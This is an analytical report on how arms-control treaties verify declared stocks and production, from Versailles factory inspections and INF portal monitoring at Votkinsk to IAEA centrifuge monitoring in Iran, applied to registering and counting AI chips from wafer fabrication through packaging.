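Suppose a treaty allows each side 10,000 armed drones, and a satellite photographs 300 of them at an airfield. Without any declarations, the photograph is no evidence of a violation. If the owner has declared all its storage sites and the airfield is not one of them, the owner has to explain why the drones are there. It may say that they arrived yesterday from a declared depot. If every drone has a registered number, an inspector can read the numbers on a few drones and check whether they belong to that depot. A number missing from the register shows that the declaration was false, even if the owner has far fewer than 10,000 drones.

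The other side can therefore prove a violation by confirming a single object in the wrong place, without counting everything. The evidence can come from a satellite, a defector or a new government. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared its stock of mustard gas. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred filled munitions that he had left out. Inspectors had been visiting Libya for years without finding them, which shows that a false declaration can go undetected for a long time if nobody looks in the right place.

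According to the State Department, the risk of being caught in an inspection can also deter false declarations. Under New START, the inspected side first had to declare how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile to check. They could check at most ten missiles a year this way, but the host did not know in advance which ones they would choose.

Serial numbers can also reveal more than their owner intends. If a factory numbers its products consecutively from one, and an adversary has recovered k of them at random, of which the highest number is m, a good estimate of total output is

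> N = m + m/k − 1

If a factory numbers its drones consecutively from 1, nine wrecks with a highest serial number of 4,500 would suggest that it had made about 5,000. Allied statisticians used this method on German tanks in the Second World War. They estimated that Germany produced 327 tanks in August 1942, while conventional intelligence estimated 1,550. German records later showed 342. A treaty could therefore require consecutive serial numbers. START required only unique numbers, which are enough to identify an object but not to estimate how many others exist.

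### The chips that already exist

Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of AI chips' owners and locations. The chips already have serial numbers, and data-centre operators keep records of their equipment. The hardest part would be the initial listing, because companies have already installed millions of chips that no treaty body has recorded.

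Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. They report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers whom Epoch did not name, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Tracing chips to a country may be enough for a treaty between states, and counting the Chinese chips on that basis raises the share to 83 per cent.

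These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, though the paper does not call them that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Both match a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The difference between chips and H100-equivalents matters for a registry, which has to list physical objects.

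Epoch AI has not traced individual chips to their owners. Its *AI Chip Owners* starts from estimates of total sales and divides them among customers using company disclosures, analysts' research and media reports, with wider ranges where the evidence is thin. For Google's own TPU chips, the estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. If Google declared any figure in that range, these estimates could not be used to dispute it. The range is 1.4 million wide, enough for 87,500 clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

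Knowing who owns chips does not establish where they are. Epoch had traced only 15 per cent of the stock to specific facilities, although it was looking only for large ones. It counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, even if an AI developer in another country uses them. It also leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, but because it works from total sales, it presumably counts them under some other owner.

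The unknown part, the 3.36 million H100s in the "other" category, would fill almost five data centres the size of the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts that site's capacity at about 700,000 H100s. Most of the unknown chips probably belong to ordinary companies that have no reason to hide them and would report them if their governments required it.

A baseline would be easier to compile because AI computing capacity is concentrated in a few companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their accountants could supply most of a baseline from existing records, and Nvidia's sales records could be used to check its customers' figures. A government with legal access to both would know far more than Epoch does. But it would also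 have a motive to falsify the baseline, so the other side would want to see some of the underlying records.

The stock is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that companies add each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If the whole stock grew at that rate, the 20 million of late 2025 would be about 50 million by the end of 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity equal to a tenth of the entire stock at the end of 2025. Public figures lag behind. In late July 2026, the New York Times still gave a total of about 20 million, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

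### Keeping a chip registry honest

After the baseline, a registry would have to record every change of owner or location. New START produced a little more than one notification a year for each launcher and bomber the treaty allowed. At the same rate, 20 million chips would generate about 27 million notices a year, or 75,000 a day. Diplomats could not handle that, but a database easily could. Most reports would also have a second source to compare them with:

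| Event | What the owner reports | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Serial number, model, owner and site of each chip | The seller's invoices; the size of the building's power supply |
| Sale | Old owner, new owner and date | The buyer's report |
| Move | Old site, new site and date | An inspection at either site |
| Export | Destination and recipient | The importing state's report |
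| Scrapping | Serial number and method of destruction | The same chip in use later |

Timing would cause mismatches, as it does with chemicals. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch notes that the chips may then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and be put into use. The parties would have to agree who declares the chips in the meantime, or two companies might both declare them, or neither might.

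Scrapping is the easiest entry in a declaration to abuse. Public estimates give little help, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips. If a state declares 20 million chips and writes off 5 per cent a year, its owners report scrapping a million chips annually. They could sell a tenth of those to a secret programme, giving it 100,000 chips a year, and the declared totals would still add up. A treaty could require owners to destroy chips in front of inspectors or return them to the manufacturer, as CFE parties had to destroy surplus tanks at declared sites.

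A state could also cheat on a production cap by declaring more stock than it has. A holdings limit discourages this, because every invented item uses up part of the allowance. Under a production cap, a state with five million chips could declare six million, build a million more than the cap allows, and present them as old stock. Serial numbers and dates of manufacture would make this harder, since a chip of a model that went on sale in 2028 cannot have been in a baseline from 2027. But the state could still pass off new chips of older models if its factories went on making them. The baseline therefore needs checking both for chips that are missing from the list and for listed chips that do not exist.

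### Drones and the UN Register

For weapons, the nearest thing to a worldwide declaration is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991. Each year, the UN invites governments to report how many major weapons they exported and imported. They may also report their military holdings and what they bought from domestic factories. Reporting is voluntary, and there are no inspections.

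The register has seven main categories. Expert groups revised the definitions of combat aircraft and attack helicopters in the 2010s to cover armed uncrewed versions explicitly. The missile category includes remotely piloted vehicles that work like missiles and have a range of at least 25 kilometres, so it covers many long-range attack drones. A small drone that carries a charge a few kilometres and explodes is harder to classify. The register covers vessels of 500 tonnes or more, and smaller ones only if they can launch long-range missiles or torpedoes, so it would normally not cover an explosive boat of about a tonne. No category depends on whether a person or software selects the target.

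Participation peaked at over 120 states in the early 2000s, but in several years since 2012 fewer than 60 have reported. Some states have withheld reports for political reasons. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed about a decade later. As with chemicals, exporters and importers can give different figures for the same trade, but the figures can be compared only if both report.

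Even complete trade reports would reveal little about production. A state that builds drones and uses them itself has no exports or imports to report, and only a minority of participants volunteer figures on domestic procurement. Russia and Ukraine have each built millions of small drones for their own use. The register shows that many governments will accept a common form that covers armed drones, but it does not show whether they would give honest figures for weapons they consider vital in a war.

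A compulsory declaration on the CFE model would fill some of these gaps, but its timetable was designed for weapons that last for years. A drone unit that holds 500 attack drones and uses 50 a day would reach the 10 per cent threshold on the first day of fighting. By the five-day reporting deadline, it would have used half its stock, or received a new delivery and be back at 500. For weapons like these, declarations of factory shipments would stay accurate for longer than declarations of unit holdings.

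## Monitoring weapons production lines since 1919

Watching factories is the most direct way to check what a state says they have shipped. Foreign inspectors have done this in Germany, the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq and Iran. Some could go anywhere in the country without warning, while others could only stand outside a single gate. Inspectors with wider powers did not always get better results.

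### German arms plants after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, capped its guns, rifles and ammunition, and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It also allowed Germany to make the permitted weapons only in factories that the Allies had approved, and required it to close the others or convert them to civilian work (Tanner, 1992, *From Versailles to Baghdad*). Germany also had to report where its arms factories were and what they were doing (treaty articles in Office of the Historian, *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*).

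A commission of French, British, Italian, Belgian and Japanese officers checked Germany's compliance with the treaty, and Germany paid the costs. About 400 officers worked in Germany with some 1,000 support staff, and the treaty let them go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. They made 33,381 inspections in about 39 months of active work, about 845 a month.

The commission also wanted to station officers permanently at the most important plants. The German government objected that a right to visit as often as necessary did not include a right to remain. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who chaired the Allied committee that oversaw the commission, overruled the objection, and eight officers took up permanent posts in Essen, a centre of the arms industry.

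The commission never obtained a reliable baseline. The treaty came into force late, and by then the German army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons with no Allied officer watching. Germany and the Allies disagreed about how many weapons the army had already destroyed. The treaty also failed to define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether to count things like sporting rifles.

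Inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns at one plant in Saxony. To find more such stocks, the commission paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of what they revealed, with money Germany had to supply. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people.

The commission did best with weapons that already existed. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and 104,000 machine guns. In a later general inspection, the commission made more than 2,000 visits over five months and found compliance in 95 per cent of cases.

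The commission did much worse at stopping preparations to build new weapons. Foch had wanted the treaty to control military spending, but the Allies left this out, and Germany invested heavily in weapons research. According to Tanner, General Hans von Seeckt was planning rearmament as early as 1920. German crews later trained with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no authority.

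The monitoring ended for political reasons. After French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, Germany stopped cooperating and inspections almost ceased for two years. That year the Allies also replaced majority voting in the commission with unanimity. This gave Britain a veto over an operation that France had dominated, and the work slowed.

Relations with Germany improved after the Locarno agreements of 1925, and the commission's mandate ended on 1 February 1927. Brigadier Morgan, a British member, described its withdrawal as a concession made for Locarno, since the Allies knew of continuing violations. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch had certified Germany's full compliance while knowing this was untrue. The League of Nations experts who took over could not inspect sites and had left by 1930. When Germany began to rearm more or less openly in 1932, no foreign inspectors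 were monitoring its factories.

### West German production limits

After the Second World War, West Germany's new allies used a much lighter system. In 1954, as part of the settlement that let it rearm, West Germany promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons, or certain others such as long-range missiles, large warships and strategic bombers. The promise covered only manufacture, and Dankward Gerhold, in a chapter of Tanner's volume, discusses whether West Germany could have owned nuclear-powered submarines built abroad.

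The Western European Union, an alliance of seven states including West Germany, France and Britain, set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments in May 1955. The agency monitored stocks and production of heavier weapons, such as guns of more than 90 millimetres, in member states on the Continent. According to an October 1954 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the agency would make snap checks and have free access to factories and their accounts on demand.

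Each member answered a yearly questionnaire about its weapons, production, trade and defence budget, and the agency then visited some sites, according to CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre. The documents in CVCE's *Armaments control* show that inspectors at French depots found considerable differences between the 1957 questionnaire and the depots' own records. The inspectors suggested a simpler questionnaire and wanted the French to accept the visits as real inspections, not exercises, but the agency's report on French factories in the spring of 1958 still described an "inspection exercise".

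Surprise visits to private factories lacked a proper legal basis. The members signed a convention in 1957 to provide one, as the British minister Edward Heath told Parliament (Hansard, 1961). Five years after the signing, France, Italy and the Netherlands had still not ratified it (Hansard, 1962). The agency made 22 inspections in West Germany in all of 1962 (Hansard, 1963), fewer than the Versailles commission had averaged per day.

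The British government told Parliament that the agency had reported no production of any forbidden weapon (Hansard, 1960). This assurance meant less for atomic, biological and chemical weapons because, according to *The Defence Industry and Technology Base*, the alliance's council never gave the agency a role in controlling them.

The controls lasted until 1986, and no major violation is known. But West Germany hosted allied troops and depended on its allies for defence, so it had little reason to cheat. The agency's record is therefore poor evidence that such light inspection would work between rivals.

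### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to much more demanding monitoring. Each could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. This is called portal monitoring, in which permanent foreign inspectors or instruments at a factory's exits check what leaves. The inspectors could not enter the plant.

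Portal monitoring was necessary because a permitted missile resembled a banned one. The treaty banned the SS-20, a Soviet mobile missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, where it had also assembled the SS-20. According to the official inspection history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages. They also travelled in similar canisters and railcars, so an inspector could not tell which missile a closed canister held. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25.

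The treaty protected this difference of 20 centimetres. Article VI of the *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) allowed a party to build a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided it built no other look-alike stage. If the second stages had matched too, measuring them would not have distinguished the missiles. A party that assembled such a missile had to accept inspectors at the plant's gates. The United States had no missile of this kind, but for reciprocity it accepted Soviet inspectors at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

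The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, set out how to check the traffic. Besides the main gate, a plant could have no more than two exits, with sensors on them. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle that came out, and then did one of three things:

- If the vehicle was too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage, they let it go.
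- If it was big and heavy enough but the host declared that it held no such missile, they looked inside. The host had to show that any large container was harmless.
- If the host declared a missile, they could measure the canister and take an X-ray image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look in.

At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left in an average week, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but most were too small to matter, and the Soviet inspectors had to measure only the largest cargo. The threshold was at first 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. A later agreement reduced the length to 3.25 metres.

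The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how the Americans there also patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, always in pairs. Only thirty people staffed the post, which never closed. In the first year, 23 of the Americans were contractors, including interpreters, technicians and chefs. A nurse who arrived in 1991 recalled that everyone, whatever their speciality, took 12-hour shifts watching the traffic.

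### The dispute over X-rays

The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, measured a missile's second stage inside its canister while a cable pulled the railcar through. Under the treaty, each side should have been able to set up its monitoring system within six months, but CargoScan did not come into regular use until March 1990, almost 22 months after the treaty took effect. Until then, the Americans relied on outside measurements and the eight openings a year.

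The value of those openings depended on how many missiles the plant shipped. If it shipped 80 a year (an invented figure) and the inspectors opened eight canisters at random, they would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding a single SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten, they would have had a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. Scanning every canister would give a much better chance of finding even a single hidden missile.

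By February 1990, the Americans considered CargoScan ready, but Soviet officials had not approved the procedures for using it. Justin Lifflander, a former inspector, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the officials worried about how X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal. When a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March, the two sides agreed to hold it in a building at the portal while their governments talked.

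On 9 March, the Soviet side opened the canister at the Americans' request, then moved the railcar out without a scan. Two more missiles left unscanned the same day, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on modified procedures, and scanning began by the end of the month.

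The treaty provided more than one way to check a missile, so the Americans could still carry out some checks. Lifflander says the missile in the opened canister had three stages and appeared to be an SS-25. But the other two railcars left after only a manual inspection. The American commander at the site declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty rights. According to Lifflander, the Americans nevertheless classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

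### From checking for a banned missile to counting

From January 1995, the Americans at Votkinsk also worked under START, which limited missiles like the SS-25 but did not ban them. START did not allow X-ray imaging, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Inspectors measured each canister, looked it over and recorded the missile's unique identifier.

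This work was closer to verifying a production cap because it gave the United States its own count of the missiles built. *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009), from the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, said the monitoring was meant to provide some assurance that Russia was not preparing a breakout with mobile missiles, which are designed to be hard to find once they leave the factory.

INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired. Russia had lost its right to monitor another American plant a month earlier, because the United States had stopped making the missile monitored there. This left American inspectors at Votkinsk but no Russian inspectors at any American plant. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that Russia cited this imbalance in the talks on a new treaty as a reason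 to end the monitoring. The Americans left on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. New START required only a notice within 48 hours when a treaty-limited item left a factory, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

Portal monitoring could not detect production at other sites. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Inspectors had been allowed to monitor the gates only of ballistic missile plants, so portal monitoring would not have covered the 9M729 even if it had still been in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists some of what the United States told Russia it knew, including the coordinates of test launches and the names of companies that had developed and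 produced the missile and its launcher.

### Dual-use plants in Iraq

In Iraq, inspectors had to watch factories whose products were mostly legal. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq kept chemical works, vaccine plants and machine shops that could have helped rebuild them. In October 1991, the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring in resolution 715, and Iraq had to accept them unconditionally, according to a UN chronology.

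The weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker (1996) divided the UN's work in Iraq into three phases: finding out what Iraq had, destroying what was forbidden, and monitoring the rest. For the third phase, inspectors inventoried dual-use equipment and materials. They then had to account for each item until Iraq had used it up or disposed of it, or it no longer worked. They could tag a fermenter to identify it, seal it to find out whether anyone had opened it, and install a camera to see how staff used it between visits. Inspectors also flew over sites, and the monitoring plan provided for notices of dual-use imports. The UN acknowledged that none of these measures would be enough alone.

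The UN's inspectors relied heavily on remote equipment, which seems to be typical of international bodies. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed a database of 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. The analysis came from a two-day event, so the ratio is probably rough.

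Monitoring started slowly because the UN had no full account of Iraq's past programmes. It needed one to know which equipment to watch, as a report by the United Nations (1994) explained. Iraq did not acknowledge its obligations under resolution 715 until 26 November 1993, more than two years after the Security Council passed it, and made none of the required declarations before then.

Even with access, inspectors could misjudge a dual-use plant. Iraq said that its Al Hakam plant made protein for animal feed. Tucker told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that inspectors destroyed the plant after establishing that it had made anthrax. On video, a fermenter growing anthrax may look much like one growing yeast. Tucker argued that such plants remain ambiguous unless inspectors can take samples and follow how the staff use the equipment.

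Imports were easier to check, because they had to cross a border and the seller could also report them. The Security Council approved a mechanism for monitoring them in resolution 1051 in 1996. The UN's inspectors later judged that the system had given a high degree of confidence that Iraq was not diverting dual-use imports to forbidden programmes (United Nations, 2006). They were judging their own work, but their conclusion fits what investigators found in Iraq after 2003.

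The monitoring broke down in 1998, when Iraq's resistance led to a crisis. The UN withdrew its inspectors, and the United States and Britain bombed the country that December. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back, as the Washington Institute recounts, and they did not return until late 2002. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. The inspections and monitoring had probably worked better than the invading governments believed, but after four years without inspectors, there was no recent record to check their suspicions against.

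### Centrifuge parts in Iran

Such a gap breaks continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras or inspectors showing that nobody has swapped or moved a counted item. Iran is the clearest example of inspectors losing continuity of knowledge on a production line.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers limited how much uranium Iran could enrich and how many centrifuges it could use, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. A few thousand centrifuges fit into an ordinary-looking building, so the negotiators also wanted to know how many Iran was making. They focused on the rotor tube, the thin cylinder that spins, and the bellows, a flexible ring that joins one tube to the next. Few factories can make either part well enough to withstand the speed.

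Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, which the agency could count and number. Iran also declared the machines that made them, such as flow-forming machines, which stretch metal into thin tubes, and machines that wind carbon fibre. The IAEA monitored this equipment with cameras, under an arrangement meant to last 20 years.

Counting the parts limited how many centrifuges Iran could have hidden. The IR-1, its basic model, needs four rotor tubes. If Iran had made 4,000 tubes for it, there could be no more than 1,000 IR-1s, wherever they were. The deal also capped production of two advanced models, which Iran could start making after eight years, at up to 200 of each per year. The deal broke down before then, so nobody ever verified this cap as the negotiators had planned.

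The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring measures. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept running but Iran held the recordings. It would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. The agency could no longer see what the workshops were making, though it could have filled the gap later by watching the recordings.

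That possibility soon faded. In June 2021, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged the IAEA's cameras there. Iran removed them, and the agency never recovered the recordings from one. It did not install new cameras there until December. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran over a separate inquiry, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA then reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

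A few months without cameras can do lasting damage. Suppose that the workshops can make rotors for 100 centrifuges a month and that the cameras are off for ten months (both figures are invented). The agency then has to allow for up to 1,000 machines that it has never seen:

> possible undeclared units = monthly capacity × months without monitoring

Reinstalling the cameras stops this number from growing but doesn't reduce it. To reduce it, inspectors have to set a new baseline from production records, raw material purchases and visits to every workshop. The IAEA warned that this would take considerable time and that the new baseline would remain uncertain. Cameras returned to some workshops in 2023, but that did not close the earlier gap.

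The gap is not evidence that Iran built centrifuges in secret, but a government that fears the worst will plan for the upper limit. In June 2025, Israel bombed centrifuge workshops at Karaj and in Tehran that the IAEA had once monitored. Even if the bombing damaged the production equipment, it could not reveal whether Iran had already moved centrifuges or rotors elsewhere.

### What made factories possible to watch

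Monitoring worked best where production was concentrated. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at one plant, and 30 people could watch its gates. The Versailles commission had to cover all of German industry with about 1,400 staff. Iran had only a few centrifuge workshops, but it could move their equipment, and after the attack on Karaj it moved production to other sites.

Monitoring a plant's gate also required a product that was large or distinctive. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. A centrifuge rotor tube fits in a car, so the IAEA had to watch the machines that made the tubes instead. To do that, it had to know where all the machines were, while the Votkinsk inspectors didn't need to know anything about the equipment inside the plant. In Iraq, inspectors could watch the equipment and still be unsure of its purpose.

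The more successful systems all used a choke point, a place or process that the item had to pass through. The choke points were a railway gate at Votkinsk, two hard-to-make parts in Iran and the national border for Iraq's imports. Inspectors can count everything that passes through a choke point but will miss anything that bypasses it, so even with monitoring at Votkinsk, the United States still needed its own intelligence to look for other missile plants.

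Inspectors could work only if the host state consented or other states compelled it to admit them. Russia, which had consented to monitoring at Votkinsk, cooperated more reliably than states under compulsion, but its consent weakened when it no longer had an American plant to inspect in return. Iran accepted monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, and reduced it after the United States reimposed sanctions. Inspectors in Germany and Iraq, which were compelled to admit them, had much wider powers, but only as long as the victors agreed to enforce them. In the 1920s, Britain and France disagreed about how long to keep inspecting Germany, and by 1998 the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about how hard to press Iraq.

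Few plants make advanced chips, just as few made missiles, but almost any vehicle could carry the chips. Small drones can come from workshops that are numerous and look ordinary.

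## Counting AI chips from wafer to finished server

Unlike missiles, AI chips are too small to count at a factory gate, so inspectors would have to count them inside the plants. Each chip passes through several companies, usually in different countries. Each company counts the chips it handles so it can bill the next company, and a monitor could compare those counts.

| Step | Main companies in 2026 | What a monitor could count |
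|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | Registered designs, and the sets of masks for printing them |
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon for some older types | Machines delivered, moved and serviced |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind; SMIC in China | Wafers started and finished for each design |
| Testing | The foundries and specialist testing firms | Dies that pass and dies that fail |
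| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT and XMC in China | Memory stacks made and delivered |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Packages started, finished and scrapped |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | The serial numbers of the chips in each server |

### Designs, machines and wafers

A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. It cannot make the chip without the full set of masks. A register of mask sets would therefore show which chips a plant can make, but not how many, because one set can print thousands of wafers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors in a fabrication plant could check that it makes only authorised designs or that it stays below a maximum number of chips. The register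 would help with only the first of these checks.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. Counting these machines gives only a very loose upper limit on chip output. To illustrate with invented numbers, a machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour and prints 15 layers on each could complete 10 wafers an hour, or 87,600 a year if it never stopped, enough for millions of AI chips. Machine records are too coarse to check an annual cap, but they are good evidence on whether a hidden plant could exist.

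TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. In late 2025, most AI chips came from versions of its 5-nanometre process. Scher and colleagues thought only two or three plants could run that process. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process.

These plants mostly make other chips, such as phone processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. It estimated the total number of advanced wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. Its quarterly figures for the 3-nanometre process were 4 to 13 per cent higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, so two outside estimates can differ by as much as the whole AI share. An inspector inside the fab would get a much more accurate count, because fabs mark each wafer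 with an identity number and log the machines it passes through.

### How much a yield figure can hide

A finished wafer carries dozens of dies, the rectangles of silicon that become processors. Testers probe each die, and the yield is the share that pass. Epoch AI puts yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85 per cent. Yields are lower for large dies, which are more likely to contain a defect.

As an illustration, suppose that a fab declares 10,000 wafers in a quarter, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 70 per cent, and that each chip needs one die:

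> finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield = 10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000

Inspectors can count the wafers and the dies on them, but they rely on the fab to report its yield, the share of dies that work. A fab that makes 600,000 dies and declares a yield of 70 per cent reports 420,000 good ones. If the true yield is 73 per cent, it made 438,000, and the undeclared 18,000 are enough for 1,125 clusters of 16 chips. A gap of three points would not look suspicious by itself, since yields can change by more than that as engineers improve a process.

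The inspectors could ask to see the 180,000 dies that the declaration implies failed. If the fab counted 18,000 working dies as failures and has already sent them elsewhere, the inspectors will find only 162,000 rejects. If the working dies are still among the rejects, they make up one in ten, and retesting 50 rejects at random gives a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one working die (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

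But whether a die has failed is partly a commercial decision. Nvidia's H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processor blocks on its die, so a die with a few defective blocks can still pass. A fab that wanted spare dies could set a stricter standard on paper, record slightly imperfect but usable dies as failures, and keep them. A treaty might do better to ignore the test result and count every die as good until the fab has crushed it.

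### Packaging and memory

A bare die is of little use for AI until a packaging plant joins it to memory. The plant places one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's version of the process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities.

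Few other products need CoWoS packaging or HBM. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the same four designers that used a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers took about 87 per cent of its CoWoS capacity and 90 per cent of the HBM market by value. A monitor at these steps would therefore count mostly AI chips, but would need the companies' own records because public figures for packaging are also rough. Epoch AI used forecasts of 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026, while Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports that TSMC is aiming for 140,000.

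In the illustration, the fab sends its 420,000 declared dies to a packaging plant. If 97 per cent of the packages work, the plant produces 407,400 finished chips and 12,600 failures. Inspectors can count both, so they don't need to estimate a yield. The fab's 18,000 undeclared dies would have to be packaged at another plant to become chips.

If each chip takes six memory stacks, that plant would need 108,000 stacks for its 18,000 chips, while the declared packages would need 2.52 million. If the memory makers' delivery records match the stacks that inspectors find at the declared plant, whether packaged or in storage, to within 0.2 per cent, the error is about 5,040 stacks, enough for 840 chips. Counting packages and memory therefore reduces the number of chips that could go undetected from 18,000 to 840, and inspectors do not need to know the fab's true yield.

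This works only if the monitor covers every memory maker, the parties declared their existing memory stocks at the start, and the hidden chips use HBM.

### Balancing the books

For each plant, and for each country, a monitor could turn the basic stock equation into a running balance:

> opening stock + production − transfers − scrap − closing stock = 0

Transfers here mean deliveries out minus deliveries in. Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar balance and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Chips are counted as whole objects, so a remainder means someone has made a mistake or chips are missing.

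Suppose the packaging plant starts the quarter with 30,000 finished chips, makes 407,400, ships 390,000 and destroys 2,400. It should have 45,000 left. If inspectors find only 44,100, then 900 chips are unaccounted for, and the serial numbers will show which ones.

The count also has to include unfinished chips. Packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment, and Nvidia should make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so about 900,000 would be in this stage at any moment. If inspectors visited one plant on Monday and another on Friday, a company could hide missing chips by trucking others from the first plant to the second, where they would be counted again. Inspectors would need to count at all the plants on the same day or seal the stock between visits.

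Sales are a poor substitute for production figures because finished chips can go unsold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers once exports were allowed. Earlier that year, American export restrictions had left 600,000 to 700,000 of its H20s unsold. Epoch AI had to add both groups to its estimates manually, because the chips had used up wafers and memory without appearing in revenue. The H200s alone had the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s. Under a production cap, these chips would count as soon as Nvidia's suppliers finished them, whether or not anyone bought them.

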